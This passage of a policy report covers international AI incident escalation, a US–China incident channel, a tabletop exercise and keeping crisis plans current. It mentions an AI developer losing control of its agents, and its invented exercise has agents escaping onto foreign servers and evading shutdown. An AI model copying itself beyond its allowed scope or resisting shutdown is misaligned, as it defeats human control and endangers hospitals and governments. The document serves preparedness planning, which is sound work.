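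4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require other countries?
7. Has it caused permanent damage that affects another country?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

Officials would then escalate the incident, send other governments an alert or take no international action. If the answer to the third question is yes, they would escalate immediately, even if nobody has yet been hurt. This rule is modeled on the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report any case of smallpox. By this standard, OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July would probably have justified a call on the day the company noticed it.

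Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events but less well for harms made up of many small cases. For example, users of the chatbot Grok were at one point creating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. No single image would have reached the threshold, so officials had to assess the images together.

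Some harms have no clear start or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that responded to any such harm would always be active, so Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in its rate, severity or distribution, as banks do with fraud losses. That is sensible, but nobody yet has a reliable baseline. The team's trial was also small and tested criteria the team had designed itself.

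### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have tried to set up an emergency line for AI before. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes talks in Switzerland in 2024, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Alarm in both capitals about Claude Mythos Preview revived the idea of such a line in May 2026.

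In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to begin a wider dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November the practical details were still unsettled. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said the real questions were how the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. The presidents met again later that month. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that they agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement included this agreement. By early December there was no public sign that the channel was in use.

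In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that before such a channel can operate, each government needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has not completed the first step at the federal level.

Experts also differ on the threshold. Triolo expects the countries to notify each other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare system would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Starting with the lower threshold seems better, because an early call is mainly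 meant to assure the other side that an accident is not a deliberate attack, and because routine calls give both sides practice.

A hotline is useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. A monthly test call between technical staff would be a modest way to build that habit.

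### A half-day exercise

An exercise can test whether a crisis plan works before anyone has to rely on it. The invented example below takes a morning. The participants should be the officials who would take the calls in a real crisis, with people from an AI developer, a cloud company and a hospital playing their own roles. In the scenario, AI agents from a developer's internal test have copied themselves onto rented servers in Britain and two other countries.

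| Time | Message | Decision | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The developer reports the escape | Who leads, and whom do they call? | Nobody has taken charge after 15 minutes, or a phone number doesn't work |
| 09:40 | A hospital group loses its booking system, and nobody knows why | Should other hospitals get a warning? | The team waits for proof that the agents are responsible |
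| 10:20 | The cloud company wants a legal order before it disconnects the servers | Which power applies, and who can sign? | Nobody can name the power, or the only person who can sign is away |
| 11:00 | A foreign government asks whether Britain is attacking it | Who replies, and what evidence can they share? | Two departments give different answers |
| 11:40 | The developer says it has stopped every agent, but an outside researcher reports more copies | Should the team stand down? | The team accepts the developer's word without checking |

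At 12:10 the facilitator stops the exercise, and the team spends the remaining 50 minutes assigning someone to fix each failure by a deadline. An exercise with no failures was probably too easy. Within three months the team should repeat the messages it handled badly. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016 but had not finished acting on many of the lessons when Covid arrived.

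Later exercises can take away something the team relies on. For example, the facilitator could ban ordinary email because the agents may be reading it, or make the first call on a Sunday night.

### How plans decay

Parts of a crisis plan go out of date at different speeds. People change jobs, so someone should test the contact list every month. Trigger levels need review every three months, because capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Planners could reasonably update the scenarios and exercises every six months, and the description of who holds which legal powers every year or whenever a relevant law passes.

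A major incident or a sudden jump in capability should bring all these dates forward. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

The measures used for triggers also become outdated. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. A trigger set above that ceiling can never fire, so a trigger that hasn't fired may only mean that the test has stopped working. Each trigger should therefore include a rule for when to replace its measure, for example once the best models pass 80% of the test.

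Officials tend to keep old plans because keeping them requires no decision. Mengesha and colleagues point out that America's planning scenarios, which focused heavily on terrorism, continued to shape the government's list of required capabilities long after the threats had changed. An expiry date would force the responsible minister to renew the plan or admit publicly that the country no longer had one.
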